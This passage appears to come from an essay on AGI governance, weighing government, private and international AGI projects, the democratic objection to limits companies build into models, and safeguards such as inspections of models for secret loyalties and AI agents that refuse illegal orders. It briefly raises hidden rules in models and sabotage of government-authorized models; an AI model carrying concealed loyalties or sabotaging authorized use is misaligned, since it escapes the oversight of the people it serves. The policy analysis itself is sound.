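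Supporters also say a public project would be more accountable, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders. That is generally true, but voters could not judge the Manhattan Project because it was kept secret from them. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about it, and that Vice President Harry Truman did not know about it until he became president.

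A private company also has a more powerful institution above it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* notes that a government can take over a company that is becoming too powerful, but nobody inside the country can easily do the same to a government project. Other countries might try to hold the project accountable by threatening war or withholding parts of the chip supply chain, but both are very dangerous.

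Unlike the earlier note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours an international project over regulated private companies. It accepts that this would concentrate power and might reduce innovation, but expects less racing and better security. Several governments in one project could restrain each other in a way that one president's agencies could not, so the two notes disagree less than they seem to.

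For a founder, the design of a project may matter more than the number of projects. One compromise in the 2024 note is a central project that does only the main training and safety tests, then shares models slightly behind its best with private companies that adapt and sell them. This arrangement would keep some independent experts outside the government, and they would notice immediately if officials cut off their access.

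### The democratic objection

It may seem wrong for a company to design any of these limits. Nobody elected Amodei or Altman, and voters should be able to choose a government that uses AI in ways the labs dislike. A rule hidden in a model would be especially hard to defend, because legislators could not debate or repeal a rule they did not know about. The companies may also claim that a limit serves the public when it mainly protects their business.

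This objection is strongest against Bostrom's foreign off switches, which would let other countries block decisions that American voters supported. He replies that a US project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He also estimates that control of the project would be more unequal than share ownership worldwide, even if every American had an equal say. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 if one person has everything, would be about 0.96 for control of the project and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership.

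The objection holds despite those figures. Americans would have roughly equal votes over a public project, while a billionaire could buy far more influence over a company than a nurse could. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would still have very little say under his proposal. Wide investment might share AGI's profits more evenly around the world, but it does not give a company democratic authority over a government.

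The objection is much weaker against a company that proposes a law and leaves the decision to Congress. It is also weaker against law-following AI, because a newly elected majority could change most of the laws the models follow. Rules against coups or cancelled elections should be harder to change, but the US Constitution already limits what a winning party may do. A president who breaks a statute disobeys an elected Congress, so a model that refuses to help him may be defending a democratic decision.

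Companies still need to tell officials what their models refuse to do. If the government then wants a model without those refusals, and Congress has authorized its use, the company can decline to sell it but has no right to sabotage it.

### What a founder would still have afterwards

In the earlier break-even formula, c/(c + kb), k is the chance that a rule will bind the state. A founder should never support a rule as insurance if k is zero, as it is for ordinary usage terms and for audits that the new owner can cancel.

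Founders' shares, promises not to nationalize, overseas holding companies and compensation after seizure protect the company or its owners. They may delay a takeover or reduce the controller's losses, but they don't stop officials from using a model against her. A trust could restrain the controller today, but it would have no power after the government bought the whole company.

She could benefit more from five rules that also limit her now:

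- a ban on mass domestic surveillance that names federal agencies as well as companies;
- a requirement that government AI agents refuse clearly illegal orders;
- repeated inspections for secret loyalties, with the results going to Congress;
- protection for staff who report illegal use, whether they work for a company or the government;
- access to capable models for Congress, the courts and independent experts.

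Suppose she would lose 5 now (c) from one of these rules and gain 40 after a takeover (b) if it bound the state, which has only an even chance of happening. She should support the rule if her risk of losing control is above 5/(5 + 20), or 0.2. If she hoped to use AI to gain political power, she would lose much more from the rule and would probably oppose it, but other people would have even more reason to want it.

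The rules would work best if different people could enforce them. If three safeguards each had an independent 1/2 chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be 7/8. If a single presidential order could cancel all three, so that they survived or failed together, the chance would be 1/2.
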